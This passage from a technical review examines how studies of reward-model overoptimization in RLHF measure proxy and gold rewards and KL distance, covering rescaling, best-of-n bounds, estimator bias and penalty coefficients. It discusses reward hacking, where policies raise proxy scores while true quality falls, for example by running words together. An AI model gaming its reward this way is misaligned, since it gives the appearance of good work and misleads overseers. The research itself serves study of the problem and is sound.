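The sign of a normalized score shows whether a policy beats the reference policy. ORPO does worse than the reference policy on the pandemic task even though its normalized proxy reward rises by 1.75, which meets the definition of reward hacking that Liu and colleagues use. The size of a normalized score is much harder to interpret. The language model's gain of 8.30 corresponds to a rise of 3% in its raw score. The glucose monitoring figure of 6,000 is probably so large because the standard deviation describes the reward at a single step, while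 the raw total adds up many steps. Readers can rank methods within a task, but they cannot conclude that ORPO helped hundreds of times more with glucose than with traffic.

Publishing both raw and normalized scores also lets readers check the numbers. On the pandemic task, one of the new methods has a normalized true reward of 3.65. With a standard deviation of 0.8, this implies a raw score of −9.09, but the raw table has −9.90, so two digits are probably swapped. Readers can't check the worst-case rewards, the study's main measure, in this way because Liu and colleagues report them only on the normalized scale.

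### A common scale for proxy and gold

The gap between proxy and gold scores is meaningful only when both are on the same scale. Studies can rescale the scores in several reasonable ways, and these give different gaps.

In the earlier model, the proxy is gold reward plus independent normal noise. If gold reward and noise each have a within-prompt variance of 1, selection raises the proxy twice as much as gold reward. We also assume that differences in gold score translate into preferences through the Bradley-Terry formula. The table shows the point at which gold reward has risen by 1.

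| Treatment of the scores | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Each score divided by its own within-prompt standard deviation | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Proxy rescaled by cross-entropy on soft labels | 0.84 | 1.00 | −0.16 |

The last row follows the recalibration of Gao and colleagues, which rescales each proxy to fit soft labels (the gold model's preference probabilities) by minimizing cross-entropy, the usual training loss for predicted probabilities. A noisy proxy is overconfident, so its scores must be shrunk, and the best scaling factor here is about 0.42. This is slightly below the 0.5 that would match the average gold gain, because uncertainty about the gold score moves the average soft label closer to 50%.

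In the 2022 paper, Gao and colleagues suggest that the difference between the proxy's slope and α measures how much of the optimization goes into selecting for noise. The example complicates this interpretation because half the proxy's variance is noise, yet the rescaled proxy rises slightly more slowly than the gold reward. If a proxy still rises faster after rescaling, there must be some other cause, such as responses unlike those in the validation set.

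A mismatch of units could also produce such a slope difference. Gao and colleagues scale the gold scores to unit variance, but they do not specify whether the soft labels come from the unscaled or the scaled scores. If they come from the unscaled scores, and those had a standard deviation of 2, even a perfect proxy would appear to rise twice as fast as the gold reward.

Whether one gap between proxy and gold scores is larger than another sometimes depends on the scale of the scores. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL distance without improving the gold score, which means a larger gap on any scale if the proxy and gold models stay the same. They also found almost the same gap for their two policy sizes, although the larger policy gained less gold reward. The similarity of those two gaps depends on the scale. Suppose the proxy and gold gains are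 2.0 and 1.0 for the small policy, and 1.6 and 0.6 for the large one, so both gaps are 1.0. If the proxy's unit were twice as large, the proxy gains would be 1.0 and 0.8, and the gaps would be 0 and 0.2.

The point where the curves diverge is just as sensitive, even when both start at zero. The earlier best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.25, which peaks at 4 nats, can be compared with a proxy whose gain equals d. Unscaled, the proxy is above the gold curve from the start. If the proxy is multiplied by 0.75, it stays below the gold curve until they cross at 1 nat. If it is multiplied by 0.5, they cross at 4 nats, at the gold peak, so a reader might think the crossing marks the onset of overoptimization.

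Aouad and colleagues plot each proxy in units of its own standard deviation over all the evaluation responses. This standard deviation includes differences between prompts, so two proxies that select the same response every time can still have curves of different heights. Readers can see whether a proxy keeps rising after gold reward has peaked, but the size of the gap between the two curves is a poor measure of how badly the policy exploited the proxy.

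### Two axes and separate panels

Coste and colleagues plot gold scores against the left axis and proxy scores against the right, so they do not have to choose a common scale. Each line can then fill the panel, but its height relative to the other line depends on the range of each axis.

In a hypothetical run, gold reward is 0.9 at 2 nats, 1.0 at 4 nats and 0.8 at 8 nats, while proxy reward is 1.5, 2.2 and 3.0. Gold reward is plotted on a left axis from 0 to 1.2, and proxy reward on the right axis. If the right axis runs from 0 to 3, the proxy line crosses above the gold line between 4 and 8 nats. If it runs from 0 to 6, the proxy line stays below the gold line at all three points. If it runs from −3 to 3, the lines meet at 2 nats. Where the lines appear to cross therefore depends on the axis ranges, which plotting software may pick automatically. The visible gap between the lines and their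 relative slopes also change with the ranges.

None of this affects where the gold score peaks or how far it later falls in the gold model's own units. Coste and colleagues base their conclusions about overoptimization on the gold line, so the second axis does not undermine those conclusions.

Ahmed and colleagues put gold scores in an upper panel and proxy scores in a lower one. This removes the false crossing and makes it clear that the two scores are not plotted on a common scale. They also split the results into two figures, partly "given the difference in reward scales". One figure compares their shared-network ensemble with ordinary PPO, and the other compares it with a full ensemble of separate models. Readers can compare ordinary PPO with the full ensemble only through the shared-network curve, and only if both figures use the same gold scale.

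The gold scores are probably on the same scale across runs, since one 6.7-billion-parameter gold model judged them all. If so, the gold curves could have been plotted in one panel. The proxy scores are harder to combine because Ahmed and colleagues trained the members of the full ensemble for three epochs (passes through the data) and the shared network for one, and longer training can widen the range of a reward model's scores.

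### Z-scores without a stated reference set

A z-score is the number of standard deviations a value lies above or below the mean of a set, so its meaning depends on the set. Eisenstein and colleagues use z-scores to illustrate individual failures. In one example, every member of an ensemble gives a positive score to a long answer that does not address the request. Positive here means above average, but the caption does not specify which responses the average covers. The failure would look different if the average covered the reference policy's answers than if it covered answers that optimization had already improved.

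For their main comparison of reward models, they instead plot the average reward that best-of-n answers get from the model that selected them and from other models trained on the same data. The selecting model gives higher scores, especially compared with models from a different pretraining run. Differences in unit are less of a problem here than between a small proxy and a large gold model, because the reward models differ only in their random seeds. Also, if every model is used both to select and to score answers, one with an unusually large unit stretches all the curves.

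Kim and Seo apply what they call standard normalization to both proxy and gold scores, again without specifying the set. They measured both scores on 805 prompts after every 1,000 steps of PPO and counted a proxy as successful if gold reward rose whenever proxy reward did. When the proxy rewarded only length, gold reward rose for the first 1,000 steps and then fell. This normalization cannot turn a rise into a fall, so it does not affect the test.

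If Kim and Seo normalized each run separately, gold scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 in one run would become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so would scores of 5, 6 and 7 in another. Readers could not tell a large improvement from a tiny one. Normalization also removes the length proxy's unit, which, unusually, had a clear meaning. The proxy is the number of words divided by 100, so an unnormalized axis would have shown how much longer the answers became.

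## How the KL distance on the horizontal axis is computed

Best-of-n studies calculate the KL distance from n alone, using a formula that can greatly overstate it. Reinforcement learning studies estimate the distance from sampled responses, and two common estimators can differ by a factor of nine for the same policy.

### The best-of-n formula is an upper bound

The usual best-of-n formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, comes from the ranks of the responses. Let u be the share of the reference policy's responses to a prompt that score below a given response. If every single response has a negligible probability, u is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. The highest of n draws has the density n·u^(n−1), and log u then averages −1/n, so

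KL = mean of log(n·u^(n−1)) = log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

Real language models give some responses a substantial probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL distance. Suppose one response has a probability of 10% and so occupies a tenth of the range of u. Best-of-n favors the top of that tenth over the bottom, and the formula includes this shift in the distance, although every value of u in that tenth gives the same response. Earlier studies, including those of Gao and colleagues and Coste and colleagues, treated the formula as exact. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites a second proof of the bound.

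Beirami and colleagues illustrate the error with a model that has only two possible answers, each with probability 1/2, and a reward that prefers one of them. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all n draws produce it, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. The exact distance is

KL = log 2 − h(1/2ⁿ), with h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

At n = 8, the worse answer has a probability of 0.4%. The formula gives a distance of 1.20 nats, but the true distance is 0.67. As n increases, the formula's value grows without limit, while the true distance cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, because a policy that always gives the better answer has only doubled that answer's probability.

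| n | Usual formula | True distance | New estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The last column uses an estimator from the same paper. It needs one extra number, ε, the probability that the reference policy gives to the response that best-of-n selected:

(1 − ε)ⁿ · [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] · log([1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε)

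Researchers average this estimate over the selected responses. The estimate is close to the usual formula when nε is small, and when nε is large it is close to log(1/ε), the distance to a policy that always writes the selected response. It never exceeds the usual formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average never falls below the true distance. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

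### When the formula is accurate

The usual formula works well when best-of-n is unlikely to draw the same response twice. Let c be the probability that two independent reference responses to a prompt are identical. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula overstates the distance by at most

2n(n − 1) · c

which is four times the expected number of identical pairs among the n draws. To guarantee an error below 0.1 nats, c must be below about 1 in 80,000 for best-of-64 and about 1 in 3 billion for best-of-12,500. Answers of several hundred words probably meet even the stricter condition, but answers of one or two words do not. Researchers can check by counting duplicates. Coste and colleagues published the 12,600 answers per prompt from which they computed their best-of-n curves, so anyone can run this check on their study.

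If the top-scoring response has a reference probability of 1%, the true distance levels off at log 100, or 4.6 nats, but the formula gives 8.2 nats at n = 10,000. The true distance can also rise in steps. In another of the paper's examples, the best of five responses has a probability of 0.01% and the other four share the rest equally. The distance stays near log 4, or 1.4 nats, until n is large enough for the rare response to turn up, at around 10,000. The formula already gives 3.6 nats at n = 100. The new estimator follows these steps on average, but it is noisy at values of n where a rare response may or may not turn up.

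The researchers also tested a real model, Google's 9-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Gemma, on four prompts. For prompts with predictable answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was loose even at n of about 20. They chose these prompts to illustrate the problem. They also used the response's own log-probability as the reward, so best-of-n picks the most common answers and repeats are as likely as possible. Rewarding short answers gave similar results. A reward model that prefers long, unusual answers would probably cause a smaller error.

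Correcting the formula would move the points on a best-of-n curve to the left. Their order would stay the same, because the true distance also rises with n. The gold reward would still peak at the same n, but the peak's KL distance and the fitted α and β would change. Beirami and colleagues call published best-of-n curves conservative, since the method reaches its gains at a smaller distance than the plots show. The correction matters most when a plot compares best-of-n with reinforcement learning on the same axis.

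The formula also depends only on n, so best-of-16 is at 1.8 nats whether the model has one billion parameters or 70 billion, and whether it writes a sentence or an essay. The horizontal axis of a best-of-n plot is therefore a rescaled count of samples. Readers can compare two studies by n without any correction, but two policies with the same n may not have moved equally far.

Other sampling methods need their own formulas. *Soft best-of-n* picks one of n responses at random, with probabilities that increase with the reward and depend on a temperature setting. It approaches the reference policy as the temperature rises and ordinary best-of-n as it falls, so the distance depends on the temperature as well as n. *Rewind-and-repeat* draws responses until one reaches a score threshold. If a share w of reference responses reaches the threshold, the distance is exactly log(1/w). Beirami and colleagues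 show that researchers can estimate this distance without knowing w or any response's probability. If the M-th draw is the first to reach the threshold, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) is an unbiased estimate, so a response accepted on the fourth draw contributes 1.83 nats.

### Estimating the distance from samples

For reinforcement learning, the estimate starts from the log-ratio of each sampled response:

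ℓ = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

The KL distance, which is the mean of ℓ, is never negative, but ℓ is negative for any response that has become less probable.

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators, each an average over sampled responses. The plain estimator averages ℓ itself. The squared estimator averages ℓ²/2, which is never negative and approximates the KL distance when the two policies are close. The third averages

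ℓ + e^(−ℓ) − 1

Here e^(−ℓ) − 1 is a *control variate*, a quantity with a known mean that cancels some of the noise in an estimate. Its mean is zero, so adding it to ℓ introduces no bias. It is high when ℓ is low, which offsets part of the variation in ℓ, and the sum is never negative.

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions, using ten million samples. The table gives the standard deviation for a single sample as a multiple of the true KL distance.

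| Estimator | Bias at 0.005 nats | Standard deviation at 0.005 nats | Bias at 0.5 nats | Standard deviation at 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Squared | 0.2% | 1.42 | 25% | 1.73 |
| With control variate | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

At a KL distance of 0.005 nats, the plain estimator needs about 40,000 samples for a standard error of 10%, while the squared and control-variate estimators each need about 200. At 0.5 nats, the plain estimator needs 400 samples, and the control-variate estimator still needs about 290. Schulman concluded that the control-variate estimator appeared strictly better than the squared one.

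Overoptimization plots cover much larger distances, where the ranking changes. If ℓ follows a normal distribution with mean K, its variance must be 2K, since no other variance makes e^(−ℓ) average 1. The mean and variance of every estimator then follow:

| Estimator | Mean | Variance | Mean and standard deviation at K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | K | 2K | 10 ± 4.5 |
| Squared | K + K²/2 | 2K² + 2K³ | 60 ± 47 |
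| With control variate | K | e^(2K) − 1 − 2K | 10 ± 22,000 |

These formulas reproduce Schulman's measurements. They also show that the control variate adds noise when the KL distance exceeds about 0.6 nats. At a distance of 10 nats, an average over 1,000 responses has a standard error of 0.14 nats with the plain estimator and about 700 nats with the control variate. The squared estimator is stable at that distance but returns six times the true value.

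### The Rao-Blackwellized estimator

A language model produces a probability for every possible next token, but the plain estimator uses only the probability of the token that the model happened to draw. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use all of them. At each position in a sampled response, they compute the exact KL divergence between the two policies' next-token distributions, and then they add up the positions:

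Σₜ Σᵥ π(v | x, y₍<t₎) · log[π(v | x, y₍<t₎) / π_ref(v | x, y₍<t₎)]

The inner sum covers every token v in the vocabulary, and y₍<t₎ is the part of the response before position t. Statisticians call this kind of averaging *Rao-Blackwellization*. The estimator is unbiased and never negative, and its variance is never higher than the plain estimator's. It adds little computation because sampling and scoring already produce the probabilities it needs.

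The team tested it on GPT-2, which they had trained to write positive movie reviews. They drew 4,000 responses for each of 512 prompts. The table shows the average KL distance over all prompts and the standard deviation of that average.

| Estimator | 1 response per prompt | 10 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| With control variate | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
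| With control variate, best weight | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The Rao-Blackwellized estimator roughly halves the variance, which is about the same reduction as doubling the number of responses would give. Schulman's control variate made the standard deviation about 16 times larger, and it did not help even with the best weight, estimated from 1,000 samples.

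The control variate fails because of responses that the optimized policy rarely writes but the reference policy often does. In this experiment, they were negative reviews, for which e^(−ℓ) is enormous. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average of 6.28 to numerical instability. A lack of these rare responses in the sample could have the same effect, since the control variate averages zero only if they are included. Without them, the KL estimate can be up to 1 nat too low.

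The plain estimator's result also supports the normal approximation. With a mean of 6.76 nats and one response for each of 512 prompts, the approximation predicts a standard deviation of √(2 × 6.76/512) = 0.16, which matches the team's measurement. Under the same approximation, the squared estimator would have returned about 30 nats instead of 6.76.

### What a plotted distance of 150 means

Coste and colleagues chose the squared estimator for their PPO plots because the plain estimator has high variance and can be negative. Neither problem is serious at large distances. At 16 nats, for example, the plain average over 1,000 responses would have a standard error of about 0.2 nats and would almost never be negative.

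Most of the runs stay below a plotted KL distance of 150, and the plots cut off the rest there. The true distance depends on whether ℓ refers to a whole response or a single token.

If ℓ describes a whole response and is roughly normal, the plotted value is K + K²/2. Setting this to 150 gives a true distance of about 16 nats:

| Plotted value | True distance K, in nats |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 9.0 |
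| 100 | 13.2 |
| 150 | 16.3 |

The conclusion does not depend much on the normal approximation. If the mean of ℓ²/2 is 150, then the mean of ℓ² is 300, and the mean of ℓ is at most √300, or about 17.3. Under this reading, no policy on the plots is more than about 17.3 nats from the reference policy.

The distortion is much smaller if the calculation squares each token's log-ratio and then adds up the results. Again assuming normal log-ratios, a plotted value of 150 spread evenly over 256 tokens, the longest answer the study allowed, would mean a KL distance of about 121 nats. Training probably changes the probabilities of some tokens much more than others, which would lower the 121 estimate. It is implausible that the calculation averages over tokens, because a value of 150 would then require typical tokens to have become tens of millions of times more probable.

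Neither the paper nor the code documentation, *llm optimization*, specifies which calculation the team used. According to the documentation, the program records KL divergence from the initial policy at each evaluation step, and the PPO training builds on a library called trlx. Depending on the calculation, the PPO plots may extend about twice as far as the team's best-of-n plots, which reach 8.4 nats, or roughly fourteen times as far. According to a caption, the two scales differ because of the algorithms and the KL calculation, but the caption gives no conversion.

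The distortion also changes the shape of the curves. For large K, the square root of K²/2 is proportional to K, so the square-root axis becomes almost linear in the true KL distance. Fitting the 2022 reinforcement learning formula to these plots would give values of α and β that cannot be compared with the originals, even if the gold scores had the same unit.

The squared estimator can even rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose policy A always samples from a small set of responses, each e¹⁴ times as probable as under the reference policy, so ℓ is always 14. Policy B behaves like the reference policy half the time and otherwise samples from an even smaller set, for which ℓ is 20.7.

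| Policy | True distance | Squared estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 98 |
| B | 10 | 107 |

B is closer to the reference policy but appears farther away, because squaring gives extra weight to extreme responses. Differences between prompts also raise the average squared estimate. If two prompts have true distances of 5 and 25 nats, their average distance is 15, but their squared estimates average 178 under the normal approximation. If both distances were 15, the squared estimates would average 128.

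How the plotted KL distance is computed doesn't change the gold scores, so a run that ends below its highest gold score has still overoptimized. The claims most at risk of being wrong are those that compare different policies at the same plotted distance or compare plotted distances across studies.

### Using an estimate in training

An estimator that measures KL distance well for a plot may be a poor choice for training. Training with a KL penalty requires the gradient of the KL distance, meaning how the distance changes when the policy's weights change slightly. Changing the weights affects both the log-ratio of each response and which responses the policy writes. When software differentiates an estimate, it treats the sampled responses as fixed and so misses the second effect.

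Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out what happens when developers add each estimate to the training loss and differentiate it:

| Estimator in the loss | Average gradient |
|---|---|
| Plain | Zero |
| Squared | Correct gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref) |
| With control variate | Gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π) |

The plain estimator measures the divergence without bias, but its gradient is only noise, so it provides no penalty. The squared estimator gives the correct gradient, although its measurement is biased. The control variate estimator penalizes the reversed divergence, which is 2.08 nats in the two-answer example with n = 8, compared with 0.67 nats for the usual divergence.

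The reversed penalty also changes the final policy. With the usual penalty, the best policy is proportional to π_ref · e^(r/λ), so a response's probability grows exponentially with its reward r. With the reversed penalty, the best policy is λ · π_ref/(ν − r), where ν is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Tang and Munos confirmed in small simulations that training with the control variate converges to the second policy. They found this kind of loss in open-source libraries and in the published pseudocode for GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models.

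Language models generate one token at a time, so the KL distance for a response is the expected sum of the distances at each token. Each token also changes the context for later ones. A loss that penalizes every token separately leaves out this effect, so even the squared estimator gives only part of the correct gradient.

Developers can avoid the problem by subtracting the penalty from the reward, because reinforcement learning already accounts for changes in which responses the policy writes. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared placing the penalty in the reward with placing it in the loss, training 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems. Only the plain estimator in the reward gave an unbiased gradient, and training with it was stable. Putting the plain estimator in the loss made some runs unstable. With the control variate, training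 collapsed when the penalty was in the reward but was stable when it was in the loss, even though the gradient was biased. Models trained with unbiased gradients performed better, including on science questions outside the training task. The study did not test the squared estimator.

Two studies with the same KL coefficient λ may therefore apply different penalties, and a run with λ = 0.1 and the plain estimator in the loss has no effective penalty. Coste and colleagues avoided this error by subtracting λ times the plain log-ratio from the PPO reward, so the squared estimator affects their plots but not their training. The plots can still mislead a reader who tries to calculate the penalty from them. With λ = 0.01 and a plotted distance of 150, multiplying the two gives 1.5, but the average penalty would be 0.16 if the squares are over whole responses.

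A less noisy gradient can also change the trade-off between reward and distance. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with the plain gradient and 18 with a Rao-Blackwellized one, with λ ranging from 0.01 to 0.1. Of the models for which no other model had both a higher reward and a lower KL distance, 76% came from the Rao-Blackwellized group, and the share rose to 95% at distances below 5 nats. Two studies can thus get different reward curves because their training code uses different estimators, even if both measure distance the same way afterward.

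### Length, prompts, sampling and the starting model

Even an unbiased estimate depends on details of the evaluation, most basically on whether researchers sum or average the log-ratios of the tokens in a response. A distance of 16 nats over a 256-token response is about 0.06 nats per token. The documentation for TRL, a widely used training library from Hugging Face, describes the penalty as λ times the per-token KL summed over the response. If a plot shows a per-token average instead, readers need the mean response length to convert it, and the result is only approximate if per-token KL varies with response length.

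When KL is summed over tokens, longer responses produce larger distances. Coste and colleagues limited responses to 256 tokens, and Shah and colleagues to 1,024. A policy that drifts by 0.05 nats per token reaches about 13 nats at the first limit and 51 at the second. Responses can also get longer during a run if the proxy rewards length, and the extra tokens add distance even when the drift per token stays the same. The best-of-n formula does not depend on response length.

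The plotted distance is an average over prompts, so it depends on which prompts are used. If the reference policy already gives the standard answer to a factual question 90% of the time, a policy that always gives it is only 0.1 nats away. The distance can be much larger on a request for a story, because the reference policy spreads its probability over many possible responses. Adding factual questions to the evaluation set can therefore lower the average distance even if the policy hasn't changed.

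Sampling settings affect both the responses and what the KL estimate means. *Top-p sampling* restricts each draw to the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p. Coste and colleagues generated answers with p = 0.9 but trained with PPO at p = 1.0, which removes the restriction. Their best-of-n curve therefore starts from a truncated version of the model, while PPO training starts from the full one. Truncation at 0.9 adds a KL distance of up to −log 0.9, or 0.105 nats, per token, which could total 27 nats over a 256-token answer. The actual total is probably much smaller, because truncation changes little when one token has nearly all the probability, as is often the case. Still, the best-of-n plot places the truncated model at zero, and its distance from the full model could exceed the curve's entire 8.4-nat range.

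Truncation can also invalidate an estimate. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* function implements the control-variate estimator, which, according to the function's documentation, is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the distribution whose probabilities the user supplies. With tokens from any other source, the result does not estimate the KL divergence in either direction. This happens if researchers sample with p = 0.9 but compute log-ratios from the full distributions. If they truncate both distributions, the KL divergence is infinite whenever the optimized policy can generate a token that truncation removes from the reference policy.

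Temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, causes similar differences. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Halving the temperature changes these to 0.94 and 0.06, a KL distance of 0.08 nats. Over 100 such choices, the distance between the model's outputs at the two temperatures would be 8 nats, even with unchanged weights. Lower temperatures also make repeated responses more likely, which makes the best-of-n formula less accurate.

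Finally, the distance depends on which model is the reference. Coste and colleagues describe it in the paper as the "initial (pretrained) language model", but they started PPO from a model they had already fine-tuned on example answers. The code documentation identifies this fine-tuned model as the initial policy, so it is probably the reference, in which case the PPO curves should start at zero. If the reference were the pretrained model, the curves would start at the distance between the pretrained and fine-tuned models.

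Subtracting that starting distance would not make the two versions comparable. For an optimized policy π,

KL(π ‖ pretrained) = KL(π ‖ fine-tuned) + mean of log(fine-tuned/pretrained)

where the last term compares the probabilities that the two starting models give to responses from π. The responses change during training, so this term changes too. It can even become negative if π returns to responses that fine-tuning had made less likely. To convert one axis to the other, researchers would need to score the sampled responses with both starting models.

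## How far each study optimizes, and by what route

Two studies can measure KL distance in the same way but reach a given distance by different routes. The route determines which policies appear on a curve, how strongly the KL penalty constrains them, and where the curve ends.

### Routes to a KL distance

With best-of-n, researchers optimize further by raising n. Reinforcement learning offers more options. Coste and colleagues track KL distance and reward during a training run and plot the whole run as a curve. Eisenstein and colleagues train a separate policy at each of several values of λ and plot the final policies. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues set a target KL distance for some experiments and adjusted λ during training to reach it.

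| Route | Example | Fixed in advance | Left to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise n | Gao and colleagues | n | Gold and proxy reward |
| Read points off one run | Coste and colleagues, curves | λ | KL at each step |
| Train to convergence at several λ | Eisenstein and colleagues | λ and a large number of steps | Final KL |
| Steer to a KL target | Ziegler and colleagues, style tasks | KL | λ |
| Stop after fixed steps | Coste and colleagues, final scores | λ and the number of steps | Final KL |

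Ziegler and colleagues turned to KL targets because runs with the same λ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances, "making them hard to compare". Their controller measures how far the policy is from the target and updates λ:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new λ = λ · (1 + 0.1 · e)

Each update changes λ by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. The targets were 6 nats for vivid descriptions and 10 nats for positive sentiment, in 24-token continuations.

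Training to a KL target gives runs similar KL distances, but the KL penalty coefficient λ then differs between them and often goes unreported. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) notes that the final coefficient is often lost after training. Most modern implementations use a fixed coefficient instead of a target, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Runs with the same number of steps can also end at different distances. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL distance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps would roughly quadruple it. Their 6-billion-parameter policy had a lower KL than the 1.2-billion one after the same number of steps. Coste and colleagues doubled their usual 3,000 steps for runs against their largest reward model because optimization was slower.

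Researchers may also select runs by their outcome. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) describes discarding every run whose final distance was above 20 nats, because larger distances tended to come with repetitive reward hacking. This is a sensible way to find a usable model, but a hacking rate computed from the remaining runs would be too low. For their main PPO plot, Coste and colleagues chose the λ with the best final performance for each method, which a developer without a gold model could not do.

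### The best policy at a given distance

Eisenstein and colleagues object to measuring the trade-off between reward and KL from a single training run. At any point in the run, the policy may be underoptimized, meaning that longer training could find another policy with the same KL distance and a higher reward.

An experiment by Ziegler and colleagues supports this objection. They trained a small model on a known reward, a classifier's estimate of how positive a text was. They estimated the best reward possible at each KL distance from the reference policy by drawing many continuations from that policy and reweighting them. After 2 million training episodes, the length of their main experiments, PPO was still well short of the best reward. Further training closed most of the gap.

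The objection applies most directly to the proxy curve. A policy with a higher proxy reward at the same distance may have a higher or lower gold reward, depending on whether the extra proxy reward reflects better quality or error in the proxy. Training to convergence also has drawbacks, since each run yields only one point and differences between random seeds add noise to the curve. Eisenstein and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps at every λ and describe the result as only roughly converged.

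### Equal coefficients are not equal constraints

With the usual KL penalty, the ideal policy reweights the reference policy by e^(r/λ), where r is the proxy score and λ is the penalty coefficient. Doubling every proxy score therefore has the same effect as halving λ, so a value of λ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the proxy scores.

A normal distribution makes the size of the effect easy to calculate. Suppose the proxy scores of reference responses to a prompt have a standard deviation of σ (not the logistic function here). Reweighting raises their mean by σ²/λ and leaves their spread unchanged, which gives

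KL = σ² / (2λ²)

| λ | σ | KL of the ideal policy | Proxy gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 nats | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 8 nats | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 nats | 2 |

The policies in the first two rows have the same coefficient, but the second moves four times as far. The first and third rows have different coefficients but the same constraint.

Real reward models differ in spread. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which reproduces earlier OpenAI work on summarization, reports that reward models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters had average standard deviations of 1.66, 1.36 and 1.91 on the validation data. If the within-prompt spreads have the same ratios, then at the same λ a policy trained against the largest model can reach about twice the KL distance of one trained against the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

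Every PPO run in that study used λ = 0.05, yet two runs with 1-billion-parameter models reached about 50 and 85 nats. Both scored well on the penalized objective, so the optimizer had worked. But a GPT judge preferred their summaries to the reference summaries less than 20% of the time, and the policies had started running words together.

Published KL penalty coefficients (λ) do not show which studies limited optimization most strictly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports the best human ratings at a λ of about 0.01 to 0.02. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.03 for one summarization dataset and 0.1 for another. Coste and colleagues needed 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization of single reward models with noisy labels. With the same proxy, the ideal policy at λ = 0.01 would be 400 times as far from the reference policy as at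 λ = 0.2, although training usually stops long before the policy gets that far.

### Normalization changes what the coefficient means

Many training programs rescale rewards, which changes r/λ without changing the reported λ. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source PPO implementations convert rewards to z-scores before subtracting the KL penalty. If they use the standard deviation across all prompts in a batch, the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores affects how strongly the KL penalty constrains the policy.

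In the earlier example, with variances of 1 within prompts and 3 between prompts, this normalization shrinks the within-prompt standard deviation to 0.5, so the ideal policy for λ = 0.1 is at a distance of 12.5 nats. If different constants raise the variance between prompts to 8, the distance falls to 5.6 nats.

*Reward whitening* usually means a different step. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reproduces code that first combines the reward with the KL penalties for each token, then divides the result by its standard deviation s. This scales both parts equally, so r/λ stays the same. However, the code also subtracts the mean m before dividing and adds it back afterward, which leaves an extra m(1 − 1/s) on every token. If each response had a score of 4.5 on the last of 53 tokens and almost nothing elsewhere, the extra amount would be about −0.05 per token. This favors short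 answers and may be one reason whitening shortened the summaries in the study.

Other programs map rewards into the range from 0 to 1. The ideal policy's KL penalty never exceeds its gain in reward, which is then at most 1. With a penalty coefficient of λ, its KL distance therefore cannot exceed 1/λ, or 10 nats at λ = 0.1.

GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The division cancels the unit of the reward but makes the strength of the penalty vary. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that with large groups the penalty's effective coefficient is λ times the current standard deviation of the rewards, so the penalty weakens as the policy converges on one answer.

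For rewards that are 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the multiplier on the reward as 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers to a prompt. The multiplier is 2 at p = 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%, while the KL penalty has no multiplier. Relative to the reward, the penalty therefore has about a fifth as much weight on these very hard or very easy prompts as on a prompt of medium difficulty.

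Vojnovic and Yun's formulas show how much this can matter. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the reference policy gives the correct one 1% of the time, and λ = 0.2.

| Objective | Final probability of the correct answer | KL distance |
|---|---|---|
| Usual KL penalty | 60% | 2.1 nats |
| Reversed penalty of GRPO, no division by the standard deviation | 80% | 3.2 nats |
| GRPO with large groups | 96% | 4.3 nats |

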